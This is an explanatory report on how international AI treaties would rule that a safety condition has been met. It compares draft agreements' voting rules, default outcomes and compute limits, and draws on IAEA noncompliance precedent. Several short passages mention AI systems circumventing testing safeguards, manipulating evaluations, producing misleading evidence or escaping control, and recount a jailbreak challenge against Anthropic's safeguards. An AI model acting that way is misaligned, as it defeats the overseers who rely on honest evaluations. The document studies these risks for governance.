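# Decision rules for judging that an international AI safety condition has been met

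## What is an AI safety condition, and why must someone rule on it?

An AI safety condition is a state of affairs that an international agreement requires before a restricted AI activity may go ahead. Researchers have drafted several such agreements, but none is in force. The idea reached a wide public on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, released a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. The Institute used "superintelligence" to mean AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The statement, which Hardin (2026) gives in full in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and strong public support for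 doing so. The Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reports that almost 65,000 people signed within the month, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. US lawmakers have since quoted the statement in support of a bill, in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026).

The sentence contains two tests but doesn't specify who would judge either. Someone would have to settle whose consensus counts, how broad it must be, and whether a minority of dissenting researchers defeats it. The public test could mean a poll, a referendum or a vote of parliaments, in one country or in all of them. The Institute published a US poll alongside the statement, in which 64% of respondents agreed that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. The poll measured support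 for waiting, and nobody has specified what result would count as support for going ahead.

Critics noticed the gap at once. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, said he would have stayed silent if the signatories had written that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the "until proven safe" part because he could not see how existing research would proceed under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory who had worked at OpenAI, answered that the text was "not an actual detailed policy proposal" and that much work remained. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, collects the exchange along with a defence by Max Tegmark, then the Institute's president, who argued that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". This seems a fair answer for a petition, but it does not carry over to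 a treaty, where states' legal duties depend on whether the condition holds. A ban with an "until" clause needs officials to enforce it, as a permanent ban does, but it also needs someone to declare it over.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues used the petition as the starting point for a draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The agreement, led by the United States and China, would halt the advance of AI capabilities until development can proceed without catastrophic risk. They concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. Later, in September 2026, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI, but the next day President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as Aguirre (2026) recounts in *Statement*.

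### Three different rulings

Under such an agreement, officials might have to make three kinds of ruling, which proposals do not always distinguish. The draft by Scher and colleagues could involve all three. It sets limits on training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither.

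If inspectors suspect that a member state has secretly trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, they need a noncompliance finding, which is a formal decision that a state has breached its obligations. It concerns past conduct, measured against a written limit, and rests largely on physical evidence such as chips, buildings and power consumption.

Suppose a laboratory applies to carry out a run of 10²³ FLOP. It needs a project approval, which is a forward-looking ruling on one system. Other proposals rely mainly on rulings like this. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes that national AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, audit every model above a compute threshold. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the states in the treaty would have to ensure that development paused. Aguirre wants governments to require a licence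 before a company develops a system and another before it releases one. These licences are also project approvals, though national ones.

Finally, suppose that alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, has advanced so far that the 10²⁴ limit itself looks needlessly strict. Raising it would loosen the restriction for every party at once. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) calls the trigger for raising the limit a relaxation condition. He envisions gradual increases and notes that a large enough one would effectively end the agreement.

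A relaxation ruling is the most consequential of these. A mistaken project approval lets through one system, which the authorities are already watching. After a mistaken relaxation, developers in every member state may train at the new scale, and no one has to examine each system unless the agreement still requires project approvals at that scale. The rulings also require different skills. Being good at finding hidden chips does not qualify an inspector to judge whether an alignment method will work on a model that does not exist yet.

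### The parts of a decision rule

A decision rule is the set of provisions that determine how a ruling is made. For example, an agreement might cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and allow a rise to 10²⁵ once reliable methods exist for controlling models trained with that much compute. The details in the right-hand column are invented.

| Part | What it settles | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Who may put the question | Any member state |
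| Fact-finder | Who gathers and assesses the evidence | A scientific panel, which tests the control methods and reports |
| Decider | Whose ruling has legal effect | A board of ten member states |
| Vote | How much agreement a ruling needs | Eight of the ten |
| Default outcome | What happens if the board reaches no decision | The limit stays at 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Review | When the board may reopen the question | After one year, or sooner on new evidence |

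Changing any line of the table can change the result, even if the evidence stays the same. If only one state could propose an increase, that state could block every increase by not proposing one, whatever the voting rule. The default outcome matters at least as much as the vote. If seven members favour raising the limit and three oppose it, the limit stays because raising it takes eight votes, and three states have kept a restriction in place for everybody. If the limit instead lapsed after five years unless eight members voted to extend it, a vote of seven to three in favour of extending it would fail, and three states would have ended the restriction for everybody.

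AI can still advance while the limit stays, because better algorithms and data let developers train a more capable model each year with the same amount of compute. Scher and colleagues and Finke both accept that a compute limit alone would not freeze progress. Scher and colleagues would restrict some research on algorithms for that reason, and would let the parties change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect. A review clause may therefore have to allow lowering the limit as well as raising it. Lowering it is harder in practice, since developers will already have the models they trained under the higher limit.

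### Two ways to be wrong

The board in the example can make two mistakes. It makes a false clearance when it rules that the condition holds and the condition does not. It makes a false refusal when the condition holds and it fails to rule so, which can happen without a vote if the board lets the default outcome stand.

A false clearance could harm everyone, including people in countries that never joined the agreement and had no seat on the board. Scher and colleagues are most concerned about AI systems that escape human control and permanently disempower humanity, perhaps to the point of extinction. They argue that even a 10% chance of this is unacceptable. Other experts put the danger lower and so see a false clearance as a less serious error. Even so, if a false clearance did lead to a permanent loss of control, nobody would be able to correct it.

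The harms of a false refusal are more ordinary. The drawbacks of a halt that Scher and colleagues acknowledge include beneficial AI that nobody gets to use, costs to industry and financial markets, the loss of the American lead, some risk of authoritarian abuse, and leaks of sensitive information through inspections. A justified halt has these drawbacks too, but under a false refusal they continue with no gain in safety. Developers and the states that host them feel the losses first and know what they are losing, while a patient who would have had a new drug two years earlier probably never finds out.

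The board can correct a false refusal at its next meeting, but only if the agreement is still in force, so it should not simply refuse whenever it is in doubt. Finke expects states to become more likely to violate the agreement if it restricts their freedom of action too much. He also considers the possibility that a state outside the agreement catches up while the members wait, and notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. If a long false refusal drives out a major power, development may resume with no limits at all, an outcome very similar to that of wrongly ruling that the condition had been met.

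### Why the condition cannot apply itself

A condition still needs a judge even if its drafters replace words like "safely" and "broad", on which honest people differ, with numbers. Suppose the condition is that the world goes a year with few harmful AI incidents. Finke cites a database that records 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. Somebody had to decide what to count, and whether to blame the system, its user or its manufacturer. Even a perfect count would cover the models that the agreement permits, while the ruling is about the more powerful ones that it forbids.

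Technical tests have the same difficulty. The UK's AI safety institute has said that evaluations cannot currently serve as a "certification" that a system is safe, and Scholefield and colleagues give some of the reasons. Small changes in a test's wording can change the result considerably, and no tester can foresee every way a system might cause harm. A pass can also be misleading, as in an experiment Finke describes. The AI company Anthropic paid testers to try to break an AI system's safeguards against harmful output. In about 3,000 hours, no tester broke through on all ten test cases, though many broke through on some. Anthropic then opened a similar challenge to the public, and within five days several people had beaten every part of it. If a treaty had made "no tester defeats every case" its condition, the ruling would have depended on when testing stopped and who took part, and a person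 or body would have had to decide both.

A fixed formula also cannot detect when parties try to manipulate the condition or when AI systems produce misleading evidence. Finke expects companies with money at stake to try to satisfy the letter of the condition regardless of its purpose, and others to try to keep the restriction in place after the danger has passed, by causing incidents if necessary. The AI systems may also produce misleading evidence themselves. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the President of the Republic of Finland, refers to recent cases of capable systems circumventing testing safeguards.

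A fixed date comes closest to a condition that no one has to rule on. Finke grades possible conditions on criteria that include accuracy (how well they capture whether the parties have dealt with the risk) and verifiability (how plainly one can tell that the condition holds). A time limit scores high on verifiability because anyone can tell when it has passed. It scores low on accuracy because the passing of five years is no evidence that AI has become safer. Developers who expect the limit to lapse can also spend the last of those years preparing to race. Another possible condition is progress in preparedness, Finke's term for advances in safety research together with society's ability to absorb the effects of AI. It scores high on accuracy but only medium on verifiability, because experts can disagree about whether the progress is enough.

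Finke concludes that verifiability "generally trades off against accuracy". His grades are his own qualitative judgements, and one of his candidates, a right to withdraw after extraordinary events, scores low on both counts. Still, the pattern is easy to find elsewhere. The Office of Senator Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* describes a US bill that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has established clear rules and review processes. An observer could quickly confirm that the agency exists and has published its procedures, but that would show very little about whether the next model is dangerous.

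Finke thinks governments should put accuracy ahead of verifiability when choosing a condition if they fear AI about as much as governments in the 1960s feared nuclear war. Reasonable people could then disagree about whether the condition has been met, so the governments would need a way to settle the dispute. Finke would leave even the wording of the condition to a new organisation, and the parties would agree to it later.

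## Who would rule under the AI treaties proposed so far?

Researchers who draft AI treaties have written much more about chips than about voting. The main exception is a draft published in November 2025 by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. They describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law" and offer the draft as an illustration, but its fifteen articles are specific enough for a reader to work out what would happen if the parties disagreed. This is harder with the other proposals and impossible with some.

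### A council of two

Article III creates two organs. An Executive Council, which starts with the United States and China as its only members, sets policy and the budget. A Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General whom the Council appoints for four years, coordinates inspections and maintains the technical rules. The Council acts by consensus, so a change fails if the members cannot agree on it. Each member can also veto the technical body's decisions.

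With only two members, the Council's voting rule hardly matters, because a simple majority, a two-thirds majority and unanimity all require both votes. It would matter more if the Council grew, since each new member would have a veto under the consensus rule. Scher and colleagues leave open which other states might join, but they want to keep the number of members small so that the agreement stays easy to modify.

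Someone would also have to define consensus. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language guide to the draft, describes the Council as acting by "unanimous consensus", while the articles require only "consensus". Consensus usually means that nobody formally objects, so a government could allow a higher limit by staying silent. If unanimity means two votes in favour, that silence would block the higher limit.

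Other countries that join would have obligations but no vote. The Council may invite some of them to its discussions, and they may recommend amendments, which it is free to ignore. They would also attend a review conference every three years, but no article gives it the power to change anything. An amendment binds every party once the Council's members agree on it. The United States and China could therefore raise the limit or keep it as it is, even if every other party objected.

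### What deadlock does to the limit

Under Article III, the technical body "proposes" changes such as raising the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP if it concludes that the current limit has become too strict. Under Article XIV, it "may change" the definitions itself, subject to the Council's veto. If either Council member objects, the old limit stays under both wordings. If neither responds, the proposal fails under Article III, but the change takes effect under Article XIV. The commentary on Article XIV supports the stricter reading, in which the Council must approve changes, since it counts the need for Council consensus as a protection against pressure to relax the thresholds. A final text would have to settle the point, because the looser reading would let a government allow a change by staying silent, without having approved it.

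A higher compute limit would not make superintelligence legal either, because Article I bans it at any level of compute. Changing the purpose of an article takes an amendment, which again needs both Council members. The agreement also has no end date. Under the ordinary process for relaxing the restriction, it therefore continues indefinitely by default.

That default would weaken the limit over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, after two years a limit fixed at 10²⁴ FLOP would allow a model as capable as one that previously needed nine times as much compute. Even with the draft's restrictions on research, the technical body would probably need to lower the limit from time to time to keep it equally strict, and one Council member could block the change.

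If inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General may immediately change the compute limits, the size of chip cluster that inspectors must monitor, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change needs the Council's approval to last more than thirty days, and either member can refuse.

Suppose researchers discover a method that makes a model trained with 10²³ FLOP as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ used to be. The Director-General lowers the limit to 10²³ on 1 March, but only one of the United States and China approves the change. On 31 March the limit returns to 10²⁴, although the method still exists and people have had a month to read about it. Disagreement between the two countries keeps the ordinary limit in place and cancels an emergency one, so deadlock leaves the original number in force even if the evidence now supports a different one.

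The draft has no rule on whether the Director-General may issue the same change again on the thirty-first day. If reissuing is allowed, the Director-General could keep a tighter limit in place month after month. If it isn't, the emergency power can keep the limit in place for only thirty days. The limit might end even sooner, because under the commentary on Article III any Council member could veto the technical body's quick decisions, and the draft does not clearly delay that veto until the thirty days are over.

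The clause also allows the Director-General to loosen the limit. If a country outside the agreement were about to overtake its members, a Director-General might decide that holding back was the greater security risk and raise the limit for a month. According to the draft, sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, so 10,000 of them would reach 10²⁵ in under two weeks. A model trained during that month would remain after the limit dropped back. Drafters could avoid this by allowing emergency changes only if they make the limit stricter.

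They could also reverse the default, so that an emergency tightening stays in force until the Council agrees to cancel it. Scher and colleagues defend careful review partly by arguing that overzealous officials might otherwise burden the public for little benefit. That worry is reasonable in most fields of regulation, but it fits less well in an agreement meant to prevent extinction, whose drafters would presumably rather be too cautious for a month than not cautious enough.

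### Approving a training run and accusing a state

The rule for project approvals is stricter still. Before anyone in a member country starts a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, its government must report the run to the technical body, with all the training code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China, physically present at the site, must then each approve it in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and either of them may refuse or demand changes. (A stray sentence in the commentary describes this band as requiring "reporting but not approval", but the article itself requires approval and so does the summary from MIRI.)

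Article IV gives the inspectors no deadline and lists no circumstances in which they must approve a run, so by default the run does not start. A Brazilian university with a harmless project could be held up by an unrelated disagreement between the United States and China. It could ask its government to raise a dispute, but disputes go to the Executive Council, where both of those states sit. The technical body can exempt categories of work that the Director-General considers safe, such as medical technology, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, unless a Council member vetoes the exemption. A generous list of exemptions would partly relax the restrictions without anyone having ruled that a safety condition had been met.

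If one party suspects another of cheating, it notifies the suspect, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If that fails, the Council decides whether there was a violation. The Council also decides whether to order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Both decisions require consensus, and the articles do not require an accused member to step aside. The United States and China could therefore each block an inspection on its own territory and a noncompliance finding against itself.

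If the Council cannot reach consensus that a breach has occurred, the decision passes to individual governments. The two countries would each run an independent verification effort with their own intelligence services, and Article XII allows any party with "credible evidence" of a dangerous project to take what the draft calls protective actions. These can extend to cyber sabotage and military strikes, normally after sanctions and other measures have failed. The Council reviews the action only afterwards and, again, only by consensus. Scher and colleagues think states would act in self-defence whatever the treaty contained, which is probably true, but the draft still has its weakest procedure for the ruling with the most dangerous consequences.

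### The conditions for lifting the restrictions

Nowhere in the fifteen articles is there a relaxation condition. The report that accompanies them gives a tentative list, with the caveat that the details are open to debate:

- a strong field of alignment research that has solved alignment-related problems successfully for years
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
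- strong controls on misuse and proliferation
- a globally monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution

World leaders might add requirements on unemployment, the concentration of power and geopolitical stability.

The list is outside the treaty text, so it would bind nobody. The Council could raise the limit when none of the four conditions is met, or keep it when all four are, without breaching the treaty. The draft also doesn't clearly assign anyone to judge whether the conditions are met. The technical body has divisions for tracking chips, verifying their use and controlling research. Article XIII also lets it test new models to see whether the thresholds need revising, but these would be models that the agreement permits. No division has the stated task of judging whether alignment researchers have a good enough record, or whether a consensus among them is real.

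Finke points out a further difficulty with requiring a global project. If the condition demands that a particular state take part, that state gains considerable influence over how long the agreement lasts. A project without the United States or China would hardly count as global, so either could stay out and so hold up relaxation without casting a vote.

The report also sketches how the world might move through the halt in stages. In the fifth stage, governments work on solving the problems blocking safe superintelligence, and in the sixth they put the solutions into practice. The report gives nobody the job of declaring that the fifth stage is over.

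### A limit that runs out

Finke proposes an agreement that would run for five years. Before it expired, the parties would set up a new organisation to propose relaxation conditions, and would decide whether to accept them. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties accepted the conditions, the agreement would move into its next phase and the organisation would determine when the conditions were satisfied. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it.

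Under Finke's proposal, governments settle what the condition should be, and an expert body rules on whether it holds. Finke wants governments to approve the wording because some fear AI more than others, and a body acting alone might choose conditions that were too lax or too strict for them. Governments might also disagree with the body's later rulings, for instance because they worry more about mass unemployment than the experts do. They would find an unwelcome ruling easier to accept if they had agreed to the wording, though they would have no say in how the body applied it. Finke sets no voting rule for the body and does not specify what happens if its members are split.

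The voting rule among the parties is not fully settled either. Finke assumes that China and NATO's members, more than thirty states in all, would sign, and seems to have unanimity in mind. As a fallback, the parties could name a smaller group whose agreement would be enough.

The important difference from the draft by Scher and colleagues is that the limits in Finke's agreement can lapse because the parties fail to agree. If they reject the proposed conditions and cannot agree to extend the agreement, the limits expire after five years.

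Apart from emergencies, Scher and colleagues' proposal lets the more cautious power decide, while Finke's lets the more impatient one decide. Suppose the United States wants to resume large training runs and China wants to wait. Under Scher and colleagues' Executive Council, the limit stays for as long as China objects. Under Finke's scheme, if unanimity is the rule, the United States can reject every proposed condition for five years, decline the extension and resume training. The same would be true with the two countries' positions reversed.

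This would shape the negotiations long before any deadline. A government content with the default outcome can wait, so the others have to offer it something. As Finke's deadline approached, an impatient state could refuse to agree to any conditions unless they were very weak. On the Executive Council, a cautious state could ask for almost anything in exchange for agreeing to a higher limit, including trade or territorial concessions unrelated to AI.

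The proposals therefore risk different errors. If control methods are ready, a deadlocked Council produces a false refusal with no end date. If they are not, the expiry of Finke's agreement frees developers without any ruling that the condition has been met, which is as dangerous as a false clearance.

Governments as worried about AI as Finke assumes would have little apparent reason to let the limits lapse by accident. The best argument for an expiry date is probably that they would not sign without one. Finke ranks preserving sovereignty second only to accuracy among the qualities a condition should have, and a state gives up less sovereignty if it knows the limits will end in five years. However, New START, the comparable 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, is not an encouraging precedent. It had a fixed term and allowed an extension of up to five years. The two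 countries extended it shortly before it ran out. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired.

A compromise would keep the five-year deadline for the organisation's proposal but let the old limits continue until the parties accept a replacement. The impatient state would then lose most of its leverage and some of its reasons to join.

### Bodies with a task but no voting rule

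Other drafts say who would decide but not how. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. The parties would promise to negotiate in good faith to create an international agency, which would be responsible for adjusting both thresholds. The agency could lift the ban if it acquired "compelling evidence" that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

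No article specifies who would sit on the agency or how many members would have to find the evidence compelling. The agency would also conduct research into controlling very powerful AI. It would therefore produce much of the evidence, assess it and make the ruling, despite an obvious interest in concluding that its own research had succeeded. Separating the fact-finder from the decision-maker, and both from the people who hope to build the system, would be simple improvements.

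Miotti also provides for a conference of the parties to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, but does not say whether the conference or the agency prevails if they disagree. The treaty would take effect after only two ratifications, possibly years before the agency existed. Until then, only the parties acting together could lift the ban. The general law of treaties, in a passage that Finke quotes, allows the parties to end a treaty at any time if all of them consent, which in practice gives each of them a veto. Even a working agency might not have the power to lift all the restrictions, because the draft separately prohibits human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of compute, and the clause on lifting the threshold does not mention that prohibition.

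The treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues relies on audits, so there is no general ban to lift. The national AI safety institutes that audit the models would also set and revise the compute threshold above which audits are compulsory. Raising the threshold would exempt models between the old and new levels. The proposal describes the institutes as an international network but contains no voting rule for them. If the British institute found a model too dangerous and the American one disagreed, it is not clear whose judgment would prevail.

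In practice, the decision might fall to whichever institute has access to the model. The most thorough tests require access to a model's inner workings, and Scholefield and colleagues note that institutes may be able to run these only on models developed in their own jurisdiction. Other institutes would have to recognise the results. The American institute would then establish the facts about an American model and, in effect, rule on them too, which is an uncomfortable position for a public body whose government wants its companies to win.

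It is also unclear whether development stops or continues by default while the institutes are unsure about a model. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes should be convinced a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which suggests that development stops. They then write that states should ensure a pause if the institutes determine that a model does pose such a risk, which suggests that development continues. This ambiguity matters because inconclusive test results are likely to be common, given the state of AI evaluation.

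### Rulings that would start a restriction

Some proposals would leave AI development unrestricted until warning signs appeared. A ruling that the signs had appeared would impose a restriction rather than lift one, so development would continue if the deciding body deadlocked. A consensus rule, which makes an existing ban hard to lift, would make this kind of restriction hard to impose.

One proposal of this type concerns an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI enormously speeds up technological progress, including in AI itself. A panel of leading experts, guided but not bound by technical benchmarks and economic indicators, would declare when the threshold had been crossed. The United States would commit in advance to respond by pausing frontier development for a month and hosting a convention on new treaties. Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates, though the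 United States would probably keep control of the outcome. The plan does not specify how the panel would vote or who would appoint its members. Inaction would favour development at both stages, because development would continue if the panel reached no decision and would resume after a month unless the convention was extended.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that the two countries agree on early warning indicators. Examples include rapid growth in the share of AI research done by AI alone, increasingly sophisticated attempts by AI systems to manipulate their evaluations, and unusual increases in computing power use. If the indicators showed a dangerous capability developing faster than the safeguards against it, developers would have to slow or pause specified steps. Wagman, a former chair of the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force,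 an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, argues that this is more realistic than a permanent speed limit because neither country wants a catastrophe.

That may be true, but most of the indicators are matters of degree. Somebody would have to rule on whether growth was "rapid" or safeguards were falling behind. If the United States and China each judged for themselves, they could agree on the list and still disagree about whether it was time to slow down. Numerical triggers would help with computing power, but much less with something like how sophisticated an attempt to deceive an evaluator was.

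Wagman was responding in part to *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei called for action inside AI companies, then among companies and governments, and eventually worldwide, with independent evaluators embedded in the companies. Wagman replied that embedded evaluators address the problem inside a laboratory but not between rival states. In a decision rule, these evaluators would be fact-finders. Even if an evaluator in San Francisco knew precisely what a company was doing, China would still need a reason to believe the evaluator and a body in which to act on the report.

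In the second part of the essay, in November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The release pause is a small-scale example of a safety condition. Because the pause is voluntary, Anthropic both set the condition and decides when it has been met.

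Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, hold that the development and deployment of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. If they are right, establishing compliance becomes much easier. But a ruling on whether to relax the constraints depends on whether the agreed process is strict enough, or is now stricter than it needs to be, and an auditor who confirms that a company followed the process has not shown either.

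In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) favours the most unusual decider, a citizens' assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity and is independent of governments and AI companies. Such an assembly seems a better judge of whether the public supports going ahead than of whether a control method works. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence asked for both public support and a working control method, but the same body need not rule on both. Governments would still have to agree in a treaty that the assembly's decision binds them.

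The table compares the proposals that specify who would decide under a treaty or a planned pause. Rulings that follow different rules have separate rows.

| Proposal and ruling | Fact-finder | Decider | Vote | Default outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: change to the compute limit | Coalition Technical Body | Executive Council (United States and China) | Consensus | The existing limit stays |
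| Scher and colleagues: emergency change | Coalition Technical Body | Director-General for 30 days, then the Executive Council | Consensus after 30 days | The change lapses and the earlier limit returns |
| Scher and colleagues: run of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors and the Coalition Technical Body | US and Chinese inspectors | Written approval from both | The run does not start |
| Scher and colleagues: noncompliance finding | Coalition Technical Body and national intelligence services | Executive Council | Consensus | No finding, but states may act on their own evidence |
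| Finke: wording of the relaxation conditions | New organisation | The parties | Apparently unanimity, or a chosen subset of parties | The agreement ends after five years unless the parties agree to extend it by two |
| Finke: whether the conditions hold | New organisation | New organisation | Not specified | Not specified |
| Miotti: lifting the ban | International agency, still to be negotiated | The same agency | Not specified | The ban stays |
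| Scholefield and colleagues: risk from one model | National AI safety institutes | The institutes, with states enforcing a pause | Not specified | Unclear |
| Declaring an intelligence explosion | Expert panel, guided by benchmarks | The same panel | Not specified | Development continues |

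## How does the International Atomic Energy Agency find a state in breach?

Governments have been ruling on breaches of nuclear agreements through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) since 1991, but none has operated an AI treaty like those researchers have drafted. The agency, founded in 1957, spreads peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not use it for weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires members without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's safeguards, a system of declarations, accounts and inspections that covers all their nuclear material. Each of these states signs a safeguards agreement, and the agency's noncompliance findings are about breaches of that agreement.

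Inspectors find the facts, and governments decide what the facts amount to. Miotti's draft AI treaty would give both jobs to one agency.

### Inspectors, a Director General and 35 governments

Inspectors from the agency's Department of Safeguards compare a state's declarations with its facility records, camera footage, samples and satellite images. They also use intelligence from other governments, because the agency has no intelligence service and would struggle to find a secret plant without help. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the department, describes these methods in *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), a guide from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

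A mismatch counts as a discrepancy. If it involves a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, it becomes a possible anomaly, which the inspectors report to the Director General. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. Refusing to let inspectors in is also an anomaly. In either case, the state first gets a chance to explain.

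The Director General runs the agency's permanent staff, the Secretariat. A Board of Governors appoints the Director General for four years, with the approval of the agency's full membership, and has authority over the whole staff. Under the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, staff may not take instructions from anyone outside the agency, including individual governments.

The agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 states, decides whether a state is in breach. Each year the outgoing Board fills 13 seats with the states most advanced in nuclear technology, either worldwide or in their own region. The General Conference, where every member state has a vote, elects the other 22 for two-year terms, following regional quotas.

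This formula was contentious from the start. In the 1950s negotiations, Israel complained that no major international organisation chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method", and India's delegate warned that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and recreate a colonial situation. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces the arguments since then. Governments agreed in 1999 to enlarge the Board, but the amendment needs acceptance by two-thirds of all members and has still not taken effect. The founders of an AI treaty should probably expect to keep the first board they agree on for a long time.

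### Five steps to the Security Council

The Statute devotes only a few sentences to what happens after inspectors discover a breach. Goldschmidt (2009), in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, breaks the procedure into five steps:

1. Inspectors report the noncompliance to the Director General, through the head of their department.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board.
3. The Board makes a formal finding of noncompliance.
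4. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach at once.
5. The Board reports the breach to all the agency's members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly.

The Board may take the last three steps together or one at a time. Goldschmidt, another former head of the inspectorate, reads the Statute as obliging the Board to report any noncompliance it finds. But the Board need not make a finding if it thinks the circumstances don't warrant one, and it has no deadline for the report. The standard safeguards agreement is looser, saying only that the Board "may" report a state if the agency cannot verify that it has diverted no nuclear material. UNIDIR's guide concludes that in practice reporting is at the Board's discretion.

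Governments have never agreed on what noncompliance is. Since 2003 the Secretariat has not felt bound to use the word in its reports. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, approves, because the Board then has to take responsibility for the accusation and the Secretariat keeps its reputation for neutrality. But an accused state can say the inspectors never accused it of anything. Iran has made this argument about its referral in 2006. Goldschmidt thinks the argument is plainly wrong, because the Director General had reported "breaches of its obligation to comply".

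The Board decides by a majority of the members present and voting, except on the budget, which needs two-thirds. On the usual reading of that phrase, abstentions do not count. A quorum is two-thirds of the Board, or 24 states, so in theory a noncompliance finding could pass by two votes to one with 21 states abstaining. No member has a veto, even over a finding against itself. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, the United States and China could each block such a finding. The Board may also decide, by a simple majority, that a particular category of question will need two-thirds in future.

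For decades the Board preferred to decide by consensus rather than by vote. Gerami and Goldschmidt (2012), in *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002–2006*, write that diplomats celebrated this tradition as the "Spirit of Vienna". Because the Board was not required to reach consensus, a government that held out against all the others knew they could outvote it, which presumably made it more willing to compromise.

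### Similar breaches, different rulings

Eight states' cases have reached the Board. Findlay judges that none followed the straightforward path in the Statute and that all were politically controversial. The table lists seven of them. The eighth is Syria, which refused inspectors access to several suspected locations in 2008. The Board later declared it in noncompliance.

| State | What it had failed to declare | What the Board did |
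|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | A secret programme to enrich uranium | Reported it to the Security Council |
| Romania, 1992 | Plutonium that the former communist government had separated in secret | Reported it to the Security Council |
| North Korea, 1993–94 | More plutonium than it had admitted to, judging by inspectors' samples | Reported it to the Security Council |
| Libya, 2004 | A nuclear weapons programme that had run for years | Found noncompliance and reported it "for information purposes only" |
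| South Korea, 2004 | Laboratory experiments in enriching uranium and separating plutonium | Endorsed a chairman's conclusion, with no finding |
| Egypt, 2005 | Imported uranium and thorium, fuel rods, and experiments with irradiated material | Endorsed a chairman's conclusion, with no finding |
| Iran, 2005–06 | Many years of work with nuclear material, including centrifuge tests | Found noncompliance, then reported it about four months later |

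According to Gerami and Goldschmidt, the Board routinely reported violations to the Security Council in the 1990s. Its reporting became inconsistent in the cases that followed.

A finding of noncompliance need not lead to punishment, as Libya's case shows. Libya's breach was among the most serious, since it admitted to having worked on nuclear weapons. The Director General reported on 20 February 2004, and the Board found Libya in noncompliance on 10 March, less than three weeks later. But because Libya had confessed and was helping inspectors dismantle the weapons programme, the Board praised it in the same resolution and did not ask the Security Council to act. The Council welcomed Libya's cooperation. Within a few years the United States had removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, and in 2008 Libya took a seat on the Security Council.

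South Korea had also come forward by itself in 2004, when officials preparing a fuller declaration told the agency that scientists at a state research institute had carried out small experiments without reporting them. The officials insisted that the government had not known about or authorised the work. The Board accepted that the quantities were not significant and that the experiments had apparently stopped. In a statement summing up the discussion, its chairman called the failure to report a "serious concern", and the Board took no further action.

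Goldschmidt considers this a clear case of noncompliance, because the experiments were sensitive and went on for a long time, and because South Korea at first took steps that looked like concealment. He attributes the outcome partly to politics. The Board had not yet made a finding against Iran, whose violations were much worse, and South Korea was taking part in the talks over North Korea's nuclear programme.

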